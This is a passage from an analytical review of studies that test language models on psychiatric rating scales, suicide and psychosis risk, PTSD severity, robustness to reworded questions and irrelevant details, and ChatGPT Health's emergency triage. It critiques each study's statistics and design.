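| Estimated limits of agreement | −0.9 to 2.6 | −0.8 to 2.0 | −1.8 to 3.3 |

McBain and colleagues had expected no consistent bias in either direction. The first two rows show no sign of one for ChatGPT-4o or Claude, and a developer who checked only those rows would have been pleased with the results. The paper does not report limits of agreement, so the last row gives estimates calculated from the published standard deviations and correlations, since the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

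The absolute-agreement ICC would not have looked very alarming either. The same published figures imply an ICC of about 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o's empathy grades in the study by Badawi and colleagues, although the average shift was nearly the same size. The replies in SIRI-2 range from harmful to excellent, so a shift of 0.87 points is small relative to the spread of their scores.

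A SIRI-2 total is the summed distance from the experts' ratings, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7 and ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7. In earlier studies, American counsellors with master's degrees averaged 54.7 before suicide-intervention training and 41.0 after it, and Italian psychiatrists averaged 55.7. McBain and colleagues reasonably conclude that two of the models did as well as mental health professionals or better. But ratings that are too lenient and ratings that are too harsh add to the total in the same way. ChatGPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.865 points more lenient than the experts', a net difference of 41.5 over 48 replies, so about 95% of its total distance was in the lenient direction. If a company used such a model to check its chatbot's replies before sending them, nearly all the model's errors would let bad replies through.

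### Psychosis risk and the smallest models

Specialists look for early signs of psychosis with a long structured interview, in which they rate symptoms such as suspiciousness or hearing voices. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on the first half hour of 678 such interviews with 373 people. The researchers split the transcripts into 4,691 passages, each about one symptom, and asked the models to rate its severity and frequency from 0 to 6. They compared the models' ratings with the interviewers', using both the Pearson correlation and the absolute-agreement ICC. The last two columns of the table show how well the models' ratings identified visits at which a person met the criteria for high risk.

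| Model | Correlation, severity | ICC, severity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.509 | 0.182 | 82% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.609 | 0.419 | 100% | 5% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.724 | 0.672 | 95% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.797 | 0.743 | 93% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.784 | 0.767 | 93% | 56% |

Correlation and ICC were furthest apart for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Its ICC of 0.182 means that its actual scores were nearly useless, although its correlation of 0.509 would look respectable beside those for the depression scores from Scottish speech. Its frequency ratings had almost no correlation (0.052). For the largest models, the two figures were nearly equal.

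The models tended to score too high when the interviewer's rating was low. Such errors can easily produce false positives, because most people who are not at risk have low ratings and one over-scored symptom is enough to meet the criteria. Llama-3.2-3B found every high-risk visit, but it did so by flagging nearly everybody. Even Llama-3.3-70B flagged 42% of visits where the person did not meet the criteria.

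Zhu and colleagues argue that a screening tool can tolerate false alarms if a clinician follows up, though they admit that the burden could be substantial. A full specialist interview can take two hours, and the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common high risk is among the people screened. The published accuracy figures imply that about 63% of the visits in this sample were high-risk, and 79% of Llama-3.3-70B's flags were correct. In a service where one person in five was at high risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 36% of flags correct.

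Two of the researchers reviewed the 15 passages with the largest errors. In eight of them, the models had treated ordinary experience as a symptom, such as mistrust after a bad experience with other people. In two others, the reviewers thought the transcript supported the model's score. Each model scored each passage once, at temperature 0, so the study contains no evidence about repeatability.

### Moving the scores to the right level

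Scores at the wrong level are easier to correct, at least in principle, than scores that rank patients in the wrong order. *ADAPTS* (2026), which describes a system that scores depression and anxiety from clinical interviews, reports that the models preserved the experts' ranking of patients but were "stable yet miscalibrated". It also reports the encouraging result that stating the experts' scoring conventions in the prompt improved absolute agreement with their scores.

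Another approach is to rescale the scores afterwards. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, using recordings of 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. They compared the models' scores with the PTSD Checklist, on which people rate themselves on 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Llama-3.1-70B's scores correlated with the checklist at 0.426 but were off by 10.95 points on average. Giving every person the group's average score would have produced a smaller error, 8.94 points. After the researchers adjusted the model's scores to match the average and spread of the checklist scores, the error fell to 8.25 points, while the correlation barely changed, at 0.434.

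Like moving a cut-off, this adjustment requires real scores from the clinic's own patients. It also involves a trade-off. Models often bunch their scores near the middle, and Kaliosis and colleagues warn that bunched scores may rarely pass a common cut-off of 44, so severe cases would be missed. But some bunching reduces error, because an extreme guess from weak evidence is usually wrong. When predictions correlate with the true scores at only 0.44, the predictions with the smallest squared error have 44% of the true spread. Stretching the scores brings people back above the cut-off, but not always the people whose true scores are above it. For GPT-5, whose raw scores were already close to the true scores on average, stretching raised the mean error from 7.89 to 8.49 points.

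### Hamilton totals and Hamilton items

A total score can be about right even when the item scores are wrong. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, tested GPT-4o on the 21-item Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which a clinician fills in after an interview. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote scripts for ten imaginary patients, each with a set score, and took turns playing the patients and interviewing them. GPT-4o scored each transcript three times in November 2024, and the researchers averaged the results.

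GPT-4o's totals had excellent absolute agreement with the scripts (ICC 0.974), as did the nurses' (0.992). But GPT-4o agreed perfectly with the scripts on only 2 of the 21 items, compared with 11 for the nurses. It gave all ten patients a 0 for weight loss, although the scripts varied, so the ICC for that item was zero. Five times it gave a 3 for insomnia or general physical symptoms. Those items on the Hamilton scale stop at 2, so the scores were impossible and a simple range check would have caught them, though Chang and colleagues describe them as overestimating severity. GPT-4o also added up the items wrongly in 10 of the 30 scorings.

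In a total score, a missed point for weight loss and an extra point for insomnia cancel out. A psychiatrist choosing an antidepressant may want to know about weight and sleep separately, and the total does not show them separately.

The ICC for totals is also high largely because the patients were chosen to have widely varying scripted scores, from 2 to 27. GPT-4o's totals differed from the scripted scores by as much as 6 points, while the nurses' differed by at most 2. The same error would give an ICC of about 0.87 in a clinic where patients' totals had a standard deviation of 4.

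The comparison with the nurses is limited, partly because they saw the interviews in person and had written the scripts together, although they couldn't see the set scores while rating. The paper reports that they did significantly better than GPT-4o on ten items, but for nine of those the nurses' ICC was exactly 1, a value for which the test's formula gives infinity. Ten patients are enough to show that a high ICC for the total score can hide poor agreement on individual items, but too few to estimate how often GPT-4o makes each mistake.

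### Suicide risk in crisis-line chats

The most extreme split between repeatability and validity comes from a study of krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used chat histories from 100 female users aged 14 to 25, with 25 from each of four levels of suicide risk. Four psychologists and an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged whether each of 16 risk factors was present, and the weighted sum of these determined the risk level. The model judged each risk factor 30 times under every combination of three prompt styles and three temperatures, giving 4,320 answers per chat history.

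With a plain prompt at temperature 0, the model's repeated runs agreed perfectly for the two highest risk levels, but its sensitivity was 5% for high risk and 6% for very high risk. It placed about half of the users who were above low risk in the low-risk group, and it recognised only 4% of suicide plans, a factor that counts triple in the total.

At temperature 0, adding worked examples to the prompt raised sensitivity to 48% for high risk and 31% for very high risk. At temperature 1, self-agreement on high risk fell from 0.96 to 0.49, but the majority verdict of the 30 runs caught 62% of high-risk users. That improvement could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Still, it suggests that lower repeatability did not make the majority verdict worse.

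Thomas and colleagues also report agreement between the model and the psychologists, but their statistic is misleading. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and corrected it for how well each group agreed internally. For high risk, the plain prompt had the highest value of any set-up, 0.67. But a model with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 93% flags 5% of high-risk users and 7% of everyone else, so its agreement with the psychologists is at or slightly below chance. The model's perfect agreement with itself probably contributed to the 0.67 through the correction, which would mean that repeatability was counted as validity.

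The set-up may have made the model look worse than it was. For each question, the model saw only five excerpts of about 500 tokens, which software selected from the chat history, whereas the psychologists read all of it. Very-high-risk users had typically written 370 messages, so the software could easily have missed a message that mentioned a plan.

### Clinicians disagree too

A defender of these models could fairly reply that psychiatrists also disagree with each other. The table gives figures for human raters, but the rows are not directly comparable because they use different statistics.

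| What people rated | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk level, crisis chats (Thomas and colleagues) | Four psychologists | Alpha 0.63 (high risk) to 0.91 (low risk) |
| Depression severity, clinical notes (Li and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists | Weighted kappa 0.77 to 0.78 |
| 100 symptoms, filmed interviews (Lenz and colleagues) | 108 clinicians | Same answer 65.4% of the time |
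| Psychosis-risk symptoms, two older interviews (Zhu and colleagues) | Trained raters | ICC 0.79 to 0.88 |
| PTSD severity, transcripts (Kaliosis and colleagues) | Two psychology graduate students | ICC 0.96 |

The best-known figures, from the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis published in 2013, are lower still. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. Separate interviews are a harder test than reading the same transcript, because a patient may tell the second clinician something different.

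Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) compared a model with clinicians most directly, in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*. Three psychiatrists and GPT-4o read the same 77 notes about patients with depression and rated each patient's overall severity from 1 to 7. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.85 between the model and the psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 between any two psychiatrists.

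This does not make GPT-4o better than a psychiatrist, because the average of three people's ratings is a more reliable target than one person's. If we treat weighted kappa as a reliability coefficient, the average of three such psychiatrists has a reliability of about 0.91, and a fourth psychiatrist of the same quality should agree with that average at about √(0.775 × 0.91), or 0.84. GPT-4o performed about that well. The result is still impressive, because all three psychiatrists gave the same rating to only 22 of the 77 notes, and no rater could have matched all three on the other 55.

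Less reassuringly, GPT-4o's errors were mostly overestimates. It differed from the psychiatrists' average on 31 notes, rating 22 too high and 9 too low, all but one by a single point. If it were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The true imbalance may be larger, because Li and colleagues rounded the psychiatrists' averages up where necessary.

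Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, had a much larger human sample but only three patients, with depression, mania and schizophrenia, all played by one trained actor. The 108 clinicians, most of them still in training, watched videos of the interviews and marked each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. Ten models did the same from transcripts, and a panel of three senior psychiatrists set the reference answers. GPT-5.1, with a majority vote over three runs, was right on 72% of symptoms. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. Lenz and colleagues caution that they picked the best of many models and settings on the same three interviews, which inflates the best result.

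GPT-5.1 and the clinicians were similarly accurate but made different mistakes. Clinicians tended to mark a symptom as present or absent when the interview gave too little information to tell. GPT-5.1 more often declined to judge a symptom that the panel considered absent. For schizophrenia, nine symptoms depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 got none of them right, as might be expected when it had only the words of the interview.

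### What an unreliable criterion can and cannot excuse

Random error in the criterion lowers measured validity, as the attenuation formula shows, so even a model that returned every patient's true score would not match clinicians' ratings perfectly. Thomas and colleagues defend their model on this ground, since the psychologists agreed least about the moderate and high risk levels, where the model also did badly. Error in the ratings is a good reason to report human agreement beside every validity figure and to use the average of several raters as the criterion.

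Random disagreement among experts goes in both directions, so it can scatter a model's scores around the criterion but cannot put 40 out of 48 ratings on the same side of it. An alpha of 0.63 among the psychologists also cannot account for a sensitivity of 5%. A one-sided gap means that either the model or the criterion is biased, and it could be the criterion. The SIRI-2 panel, which dates from the 1990s, may have been too strict, and McBain and colleagues had no information about how much clinical experience its members had.

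Agreement among human raters does not settle whether they are right, either. The two raters in the PTSD study had trained together on 70 interviews and compared notes after every 50 transcripts, and their ICC was 0.96. Their scores correlated with the patients' own at only 0.44. On the same 187 transcripts GPT-5 reached 0.59. Had Kaliosis and colleagues used the raters as the criterion, a model that copied them would have seemed almost perfect, and GPT-5 might have seemed worse than it did. (The patients' own scores are not the truth either, but they are at least a separate source of information.)

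Disagreement between clinicians is still a fair standard of comparison, because a patient who is not assessed by a model will be assessed by a clinician, who is also fallible. It would be unreasonable to reject GPT-4o's severity ratings for differing from one psychiatrist's about as much as another psychiatrist's would.

The comparison leaves out how errors accumulate. Clinicians make different mistakes, so consulting several of them helps. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, the most common answer among the clinicians was wrong on 69 of the 300 symptom ratings. GPT-5.1 beat the average clinician, but its majority vote was still wrong on 84. A psychiatrist who underrates suicide risk endangers their own patients, but some of those patients will also see a colleague who notices the error. If every clinic in a region adopts a model with the same fault, that colleague may be using it too.

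## Reworded questions and irrelevant details: what robustness tests show and miss

Robustness tests reword the text or add details that should not matter, such as Ruth Hale's bus ride, and measure how much the model's answers change. They take much less work than a validity study because they need no criterion, so nobody has to establish how depressed Ruth is. However, a model could also pass by ignoring everything Ruth said.

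### Fifty details about a psychiatric patient

*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) audited four models that estimated a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalisation. The Johns Hopkins team generated 50 synthetic patients with 15 clinically relevant features each, such as age, diagnosis, hours of sleep and a depression rating. They then added details they considered irrelevant, such as eye colour, favourite season and a liking for chocolate, five at a time up to a total of 50.

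Each patient therefore had 11 versions. Each of the four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs (50 patients × 11 versions × 4 models × 4 prompts × 5 repeats). One prompt was neutral. The others called for the judgement of a clinical expert, stressed the human consequences, or required strict logic with a stated contribution from each feature.

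For each patient, the researchers measured instability as an absolute difference between two averages of five runs:

instability = |average score with the added details − average score without them|

A patient whose average moves from 40 to either 46 or 34 has an instability of 6. The researchers then tested whether instability grew as the details accumulated. The table gives the p-values.

| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgement | Human impact | Logical |
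|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

The abstract reports a significant increase across all models and prompts, but only 10 of the 16 combinations are significant at the usual 5% level. Eight meet the stricter threshold the researchers set to account for multiple tests. The evidence is strong for GPT-4o mini, fairly strong for Llama and weak for Gemini. Claude's p-value of 0.999 with the logical prompt is odd. If the test was one-sided, as the paper's hypotheses state, it means that instability clearly fell as more details were added about the patients.

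The logical prompt produced the most instability on average and the clinical prompt the least. Panda and colleagues suggest this happened because the logical prompt told the models to put a number on every feature. One answer added 0.5 points for having a driving licence, as a possible "barrier to accessing care", and another subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual. Like ChatGPT-4's chest-pain weights, these contributions varied in size and even direction, in this case from patient to patient. The stated contributions may not have produced the scores, though, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

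### How much instability chance would produce

An absolute difference cannot be negative, so random errors don't cancel out when researchers average it over patients. Suppose the added details have no effect and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. An average of five runs then has a standard error of 0.45, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.63. If the errors are normally distributed, the average absolute difference is about 0.5 points, which the audit would report as instability.

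Panda and colleagues found that the first five irrelevant details caused the largest single shift in every model, and concluded that even a little irrelevant information can alter the output. That may be true, but the shift is poor evidence for it. Instability is measured against the version without added details, so that version scores zero by definition, and chance alone would produce a jump at the first batch of details and a flat line afterwards. Scoring the unchanged profiles another five times would have shown how much of the jump was noise, but the 44,000 runs include no such repeat.

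The p-values in the table are better evidence, since a constant amount of noise cannot produce an upward trend. They are probably too small, however, because the ten measurements for a patient are far from independent. The details accumulate, so an influential detail in the first batch stays in every later version.

Some of the details, such as exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, may also be relevant, since a psychiatrist might ask about any of them. A model that slightly lowered its risk estimate for a patient who exercises was arguably correct.

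The audit has no criterion either, because its patients are invented and there are no real hospital admissions to compare with the scores. A score that moved by 6 points may have become more or less accurate. The audit can show that a model is sensitive to certain details, but not which model gives the most accurate risk scores.

### Reworded questions about chest X-rays

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested rewording on a much larger scale in vision-language models, which take an image and text together. Their benchmark has 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Most of the questions ask whether a finding is present. A model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but yes when the same question uses "collapsed lung" instead.

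The paper defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the model's yes-or-no answer. It depends on how many rewordings each question has. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the flip rate was 12.4% for questions with three rewordings and 18.2% for questions with five, although a single rewording changed the answer only 4.8% of the time. A flip rate therefore means little unless the number of rewordings is also reported. The paper's headline range for nine models, from 3% to 37%, is the share of single rewordings that changed an answer, so the flip rates as the paper defines them would be higher.

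A changed answer is a fault only if the two questions mean the same thing. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged would have the same answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). That agreement is respectable, but the disputed 8% or so is not negligible when the most consistent model changed its answer on only 3.3% of rewordings.

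Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that a formal human review would have strengthened this check. Their examples of flips suggest why. One uses "collapsed lung" for pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung), and another uses "lung collapse" for atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung itself). A model that answers differently to "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" may have read "collapsed lung" as atelectasis.

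Swapping in a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while a change of framing such as "Is there any sign of" changed 25% to 35%. In MedGemma-4B, the researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal that was strong for formal wording and weak for casual wording. Formal questions made the model more likely to answer no. Removing the signal's contribution fully reversed 23 of 158 flipped answers.

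A simpler remedy was to convert every question to one fixed template before giving it to the model. This cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A hospital could do this without access to the model's internals.

### Steady answers without the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced the X-rays with blank images and, separately, with X-rays of other patients. Answers that depend on the X-ray should often change.

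| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate and gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. MedGemma-4B flipped about twice as often, but its answers depended more on the image. Some of the larger model's consistency may therefore come from learned associations with the question, which rewording hardly affects. A hospital that chose between them by flip rate would have picked the model that used the X-ray less.

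The 85.0% does not prove that the model ignored the image. Suppose 85% of the questions ask about something the patient does not have. A model that reads X-rays perfectly, but always says no when the image is blank, would give the same answer with and without the image 85% of the time. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three models on a set of such questions with verified answers, at 74.8% against 71.2% for MedGemma-4B, so its way of answering was at least useful.

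Sadanandan and Behzadan propose a trade-off in which steadier models rely less on the image. Three models are too few to establish that, and CheXagent does not fit the pattern. It flipped most but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. The flip rates in the table also seem to come from an earlier version of the benchmark. They cover 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present in the Boston X-rays, but only 956 such questions remained after GPT-5-mini's check. The order of the two MedGemma models reverses on the checked rewordings of the Boston questions, where 6.7% of rewordings changed MedGemma-4B's answer and 10.6% changed MedGemma-27B's. This problem does not affect the blank-image results, which involve no rewording.

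In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the more decisive test by comparing accuracy with and without the image. They gave 1,227 multiple-choice questions to SlideChat, a model that answers questions about microscope slides of tumours. It got 74.82% right with the slide and 74.41% right without it, a difference of five questions. Giving it the wrong patient's slide made no detectable difference either.

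SlideChat had learned which answers usually go with which questions. The language model it was built from, which had not seen SlideChat's training data, got only 43.52% right without the slides, barely more than the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat was also the most stable of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested with reworded questions. An evaluation that reported only its accuracy and its stability under rewording would have made it look fairly good at pathology.

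### Training a model to be steady

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. *PSF-Med* includes two versions of MedGemma-4B with this extra training, which was applied to five of the model's 34 layers in one version and to all 34 in the other. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), a related study, explains the method, which rewards the model for giving the same probabilities of yes and no to the original question and its rewording. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right.

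The version trained in all 34 layers had the lowest rate of changed answers in the benchmark, 3.3% on the Boston X-rays, where its accuracy was 84.3%. On the Spanish X-rays, its accuracy was 40.0%, below both the 50% expected from random guessing and the 59.0% that MedGemma-4B reached without the extra training. Yet it still changed its answers less often than the original model did on those X-rays (10.3% of rewordings against 13.1%). The version trained in five layers did well on both measures, with 82.1% accuracy and 7.5% of answers changed, so this kind of training need not do harm.

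It is somewhat unclear what accuracy on the Spanish questions measures. GPT-5-mini got 5.6% of the hardest ones right, and a score that low is unlikely on yes-or-no questions unless nearly all of them have the same answer. If that answer is usually yes, the 40.0% may mostly reflect a habit of saying no, though one that held steady when the questions were reworded.

*RetiJev* (2026) describes a safer approach of training on reworded cases with their correct answers. A small model that graded eye disease from written notes was 99.6% accurate on notes in its usual style and 83.0% accurate on reworded ones. Adding one rewording of each training case raised accuracy on reworded notes to 99.5%. On notes reworded by a different language model, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 97.4%, so the small model had not merely learned one language model's style.

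### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Rewording lowered the eye-disease model's accuracy, but it often changes a model's answers without lowering accuracy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, rewording changed 8% to 23% of the four models' answers but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of them. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same with breast X-rays, where rewording changed 37.6% of one model's answers about breast density while its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points.

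When questions are reworded, new errors and corrections can cancel out, as they can in repeated runs, and a change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. Most of the changes in the mammography study were from one wrong answer to another, so comparing accuracy before and after rewording can miss most of the instability.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* measured both kinds of change in text-only models, using 200 exam-style questions with about nine rewordings each. On average, a rewording changed 7% to 17% of a model's answers. The researchers also measured the share of questions on which at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. On the harder of the two question sets, this share ranged from 15% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 37% for Qwen 3 Biomedical.

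Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 29% of those questions correctly, the joint lowest score of the 16 models, while Qwen 3 Biomedical had the highest score, at 72%. A model with low accuracy has few right answers to lose, so this measure favours it. The measure is useful for comparing models of similar accuracy but misleading otherwise.

How researchers check the rewordings affects all these figures. A common method converts each sentence to a list of numbers and accepts a rewording if the two lists are similar, but "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can produce very similar lists. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used this method in a small test of older models and acknowledges that it can miss a negation or a change in timing. One rewording in that paper replaces "auscultation" (listening to the chest) with "stethoscope". In the larger study, also led by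 Alkaeed, the clinician rejected only 15 of the 1,776 rewordings that had passed its stricter automatic check.

### Confidence, tone and a parrot

The same study gives little support for a clinic using a model's confidence in place of rewording tests to find fragile answers. It did not test this directly, but it measured how much a model's confidence, defined as the probability of its chosen option among the five on offer, changed under rewording. Across the 16 models, larger changes in confidence had almost no relation to more frequent changes of answer on one question set, and only a weak relation on the other. High confidence did not guarantee accuracy either. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on questions where it was right 40% of the time.

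These comparisons are between models, but a clinic would want to know which of one model's answers are likely to change. An answer changes only when another option becomes more probable than it, so an answer with a probability of 95% should be harder to change than one with 40%. Grouping one model's answers by confidence and counting the changes in each group would test this directly. Without such a test, high confidence can't replace rewording the question to see whether the answer changes.

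In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the tone of patients' messages and compared five models with doctors. The models and the doctors decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors on 91.7% of decisions about the original messages, slightly more than the average doctor (90.5%). When the researchers made the messages more emotional and colloquial, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but never lost more than 3.6 points, so ranking the models by stability would have put the least accurate one first.

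An emotional rewrite might change what a doctor should do, because distress can be a reason to see someone. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but this is partly because the researchers selected cases where the majority recommendation stayed the same, so the models' losses are the more useful result.

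Irrelevant details do more damage when they resemble a wrong answer. In one example from *EXCISE* (2026), the correct answer to a blood-test question was "smudge cells", but Llama-3.1-8B chose "teardrop cells" after the researchers added that the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Details that point to no particular diagnosis, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, are much less distracting. The paper also reports that a model can label a sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue, so telling the model to ignore irrelevant information may not help.

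### Changes that should move the score

Tests that reword a question or add irrelevant details check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't, so they need to be paired with tests of whether it changes when it should. For Ruth, the two kinds of test might look like this.

| Change to Ruth's transcript | What her estimated PHQ-9 score should do |
|---|---|
| She mentions that she came by bus | Stay the same |
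| The nurse's question has a different wording | Stay the same |
| She describes the same poor sleep twice | Stay the same |
| She adds that she has stopped enjoying anything | Rise |
| "I can't sleep" becomes "I sleep well" | Fall |
| Another patient's answers replace hers | Match the other patient |
| The file contains no answers from her | There should be no score |

A model that always returned 14 would pass the first three rows and fail the rest. A model that returned random scores would fail the first three, but its scores would move in the right direction about half the time in the next two, so those two rows need to be tested on more than one patient.

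Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), three computer scientists proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester specifies how a known change to the input should affect the output, if at all. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for a number and its negative, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct square. The same method can be used on a depression score, although it cannot reveal an error that is the same in every score.

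Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used both kinds of change and also measured how much answers varied by chance. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 ethical dilemmas from medicine, each with two defensible options, and ran every version ten times. When they repeated a dilemma unchanged, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. This figure stayed below 9% when the researchers reworded the phrases describing the conflict, but rose sharply when they reversed the meaning, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment.

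The reversal rules out that the models were steady because they ignored the dilemma. The repeated runs show how much of the 9% could be due to chance, which the Johns Hopkins audit could not show. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the rewordings and the plain repeats, but 9% would be three times the baseline, so a small effect of wording remains possible. They also reworded only a few phrases in each case, which is a less demanding test than rewriting a patient's whole account.

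In other studies, changes that should have mattered sometimes made little difference. *DeVisE* (2025) made the vital signs in hospital records progressively worse, and models with medical training barely reacted when they read the full notes. Such models might do very well on a rewording test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat's accuracy fell below that of always choosing the most common letter, because it kept choosing one of the remaining wrong options.

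Many changes are hard to assign to either kind, such as Whisper's deletion of hesitations from the Scottish recordings. Researchers added reassurance from a relative to some of the cases they gave ChatGPT Health, and this change is just as hard to assign, because the relative may be wrong about how ill the patient is or may have noticed something the patient left out.

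## ChatGPT Health and emergency triage: how the test format changed the result

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure based on four vignettes and one answer format. An Australian group then gave the same four vignettes to six other models and got rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how the message was worded and whether the models answered with a letter or in their own words, which suggests that robustness depends on the test as well as the model.

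### Sixty vignettes in sixteen variants

The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which combined four features with two options each: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether someone else commented on how serious the problem was, and whether there was an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. The researchers submitted each variant once, in a new conversation, and collected 960 answers. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, and users could not change its temperature.

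The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the correct levels from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They assigned one correct level to 30 vignettes and two acceptable levels to the other 30, which were borderline. The table covers the 30 with one correct level.

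| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B, doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D, emergency department | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. Its errors at level A, where patients could have stayed at home, were mostly mild, since it usually told these patients to see a doctor within weeks and sent none of them to an emergency department. Some of these errors are debatable. It over-triaged a young adult with rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 answers, but the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the diagnosis as "Hemorrhoids vs colorectal concern", which many people would want a doctor to check.

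### Where the 52% comes from

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients. One has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
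| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

The first four rows add up to 33 of 64, or 51.6%. If those 64 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. Treating the four vignettes as the sample raises the standard error to about 22 points, which is still too small because two of them describe the same asthma patient and two the same diabetic patient. Adding the textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage generalizes well to other emergencies, because each depends on which conditions the researchers included.

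The reviewer made a similar point in the second round and said that 960 answers to slight variations were not 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy agreed and added a sentence to the paper saying that the failure might not extend to other emergencies, but kept the 52% figure in the abstract.

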